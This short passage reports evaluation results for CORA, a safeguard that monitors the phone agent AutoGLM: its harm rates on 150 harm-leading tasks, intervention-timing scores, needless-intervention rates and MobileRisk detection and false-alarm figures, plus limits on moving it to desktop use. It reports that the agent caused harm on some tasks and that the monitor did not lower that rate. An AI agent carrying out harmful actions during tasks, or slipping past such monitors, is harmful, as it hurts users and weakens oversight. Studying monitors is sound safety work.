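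CORA's results are mixed. On 150 phone tasks designed to lead to harm, the agent AutoGLM had a harm rate of 3.58% on its own and 4.37% with CORA, so the safeguard did not lower the rate. CORA was much better than AutoGLM alone at deciding when to step in, scoring 85.3% compared with 39.6% on a measure that penalises both missed and needless interventions. Its rate of needless interventions was 19.23% on the harmful tasks and 0.42% on 150 ordinary ones. On another phone benchmark, MobileRisk, CORA caught 76% of unsafe cases but raised a false alarm on 54% of safe ones.

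To use the method on the bookkeeper's desktop, a developer would have to collect and label desktop actions and recalculate the threshold from them, because the guarantee for a threshold calculated from phone taps doesn't cover clicks in an accounting program.
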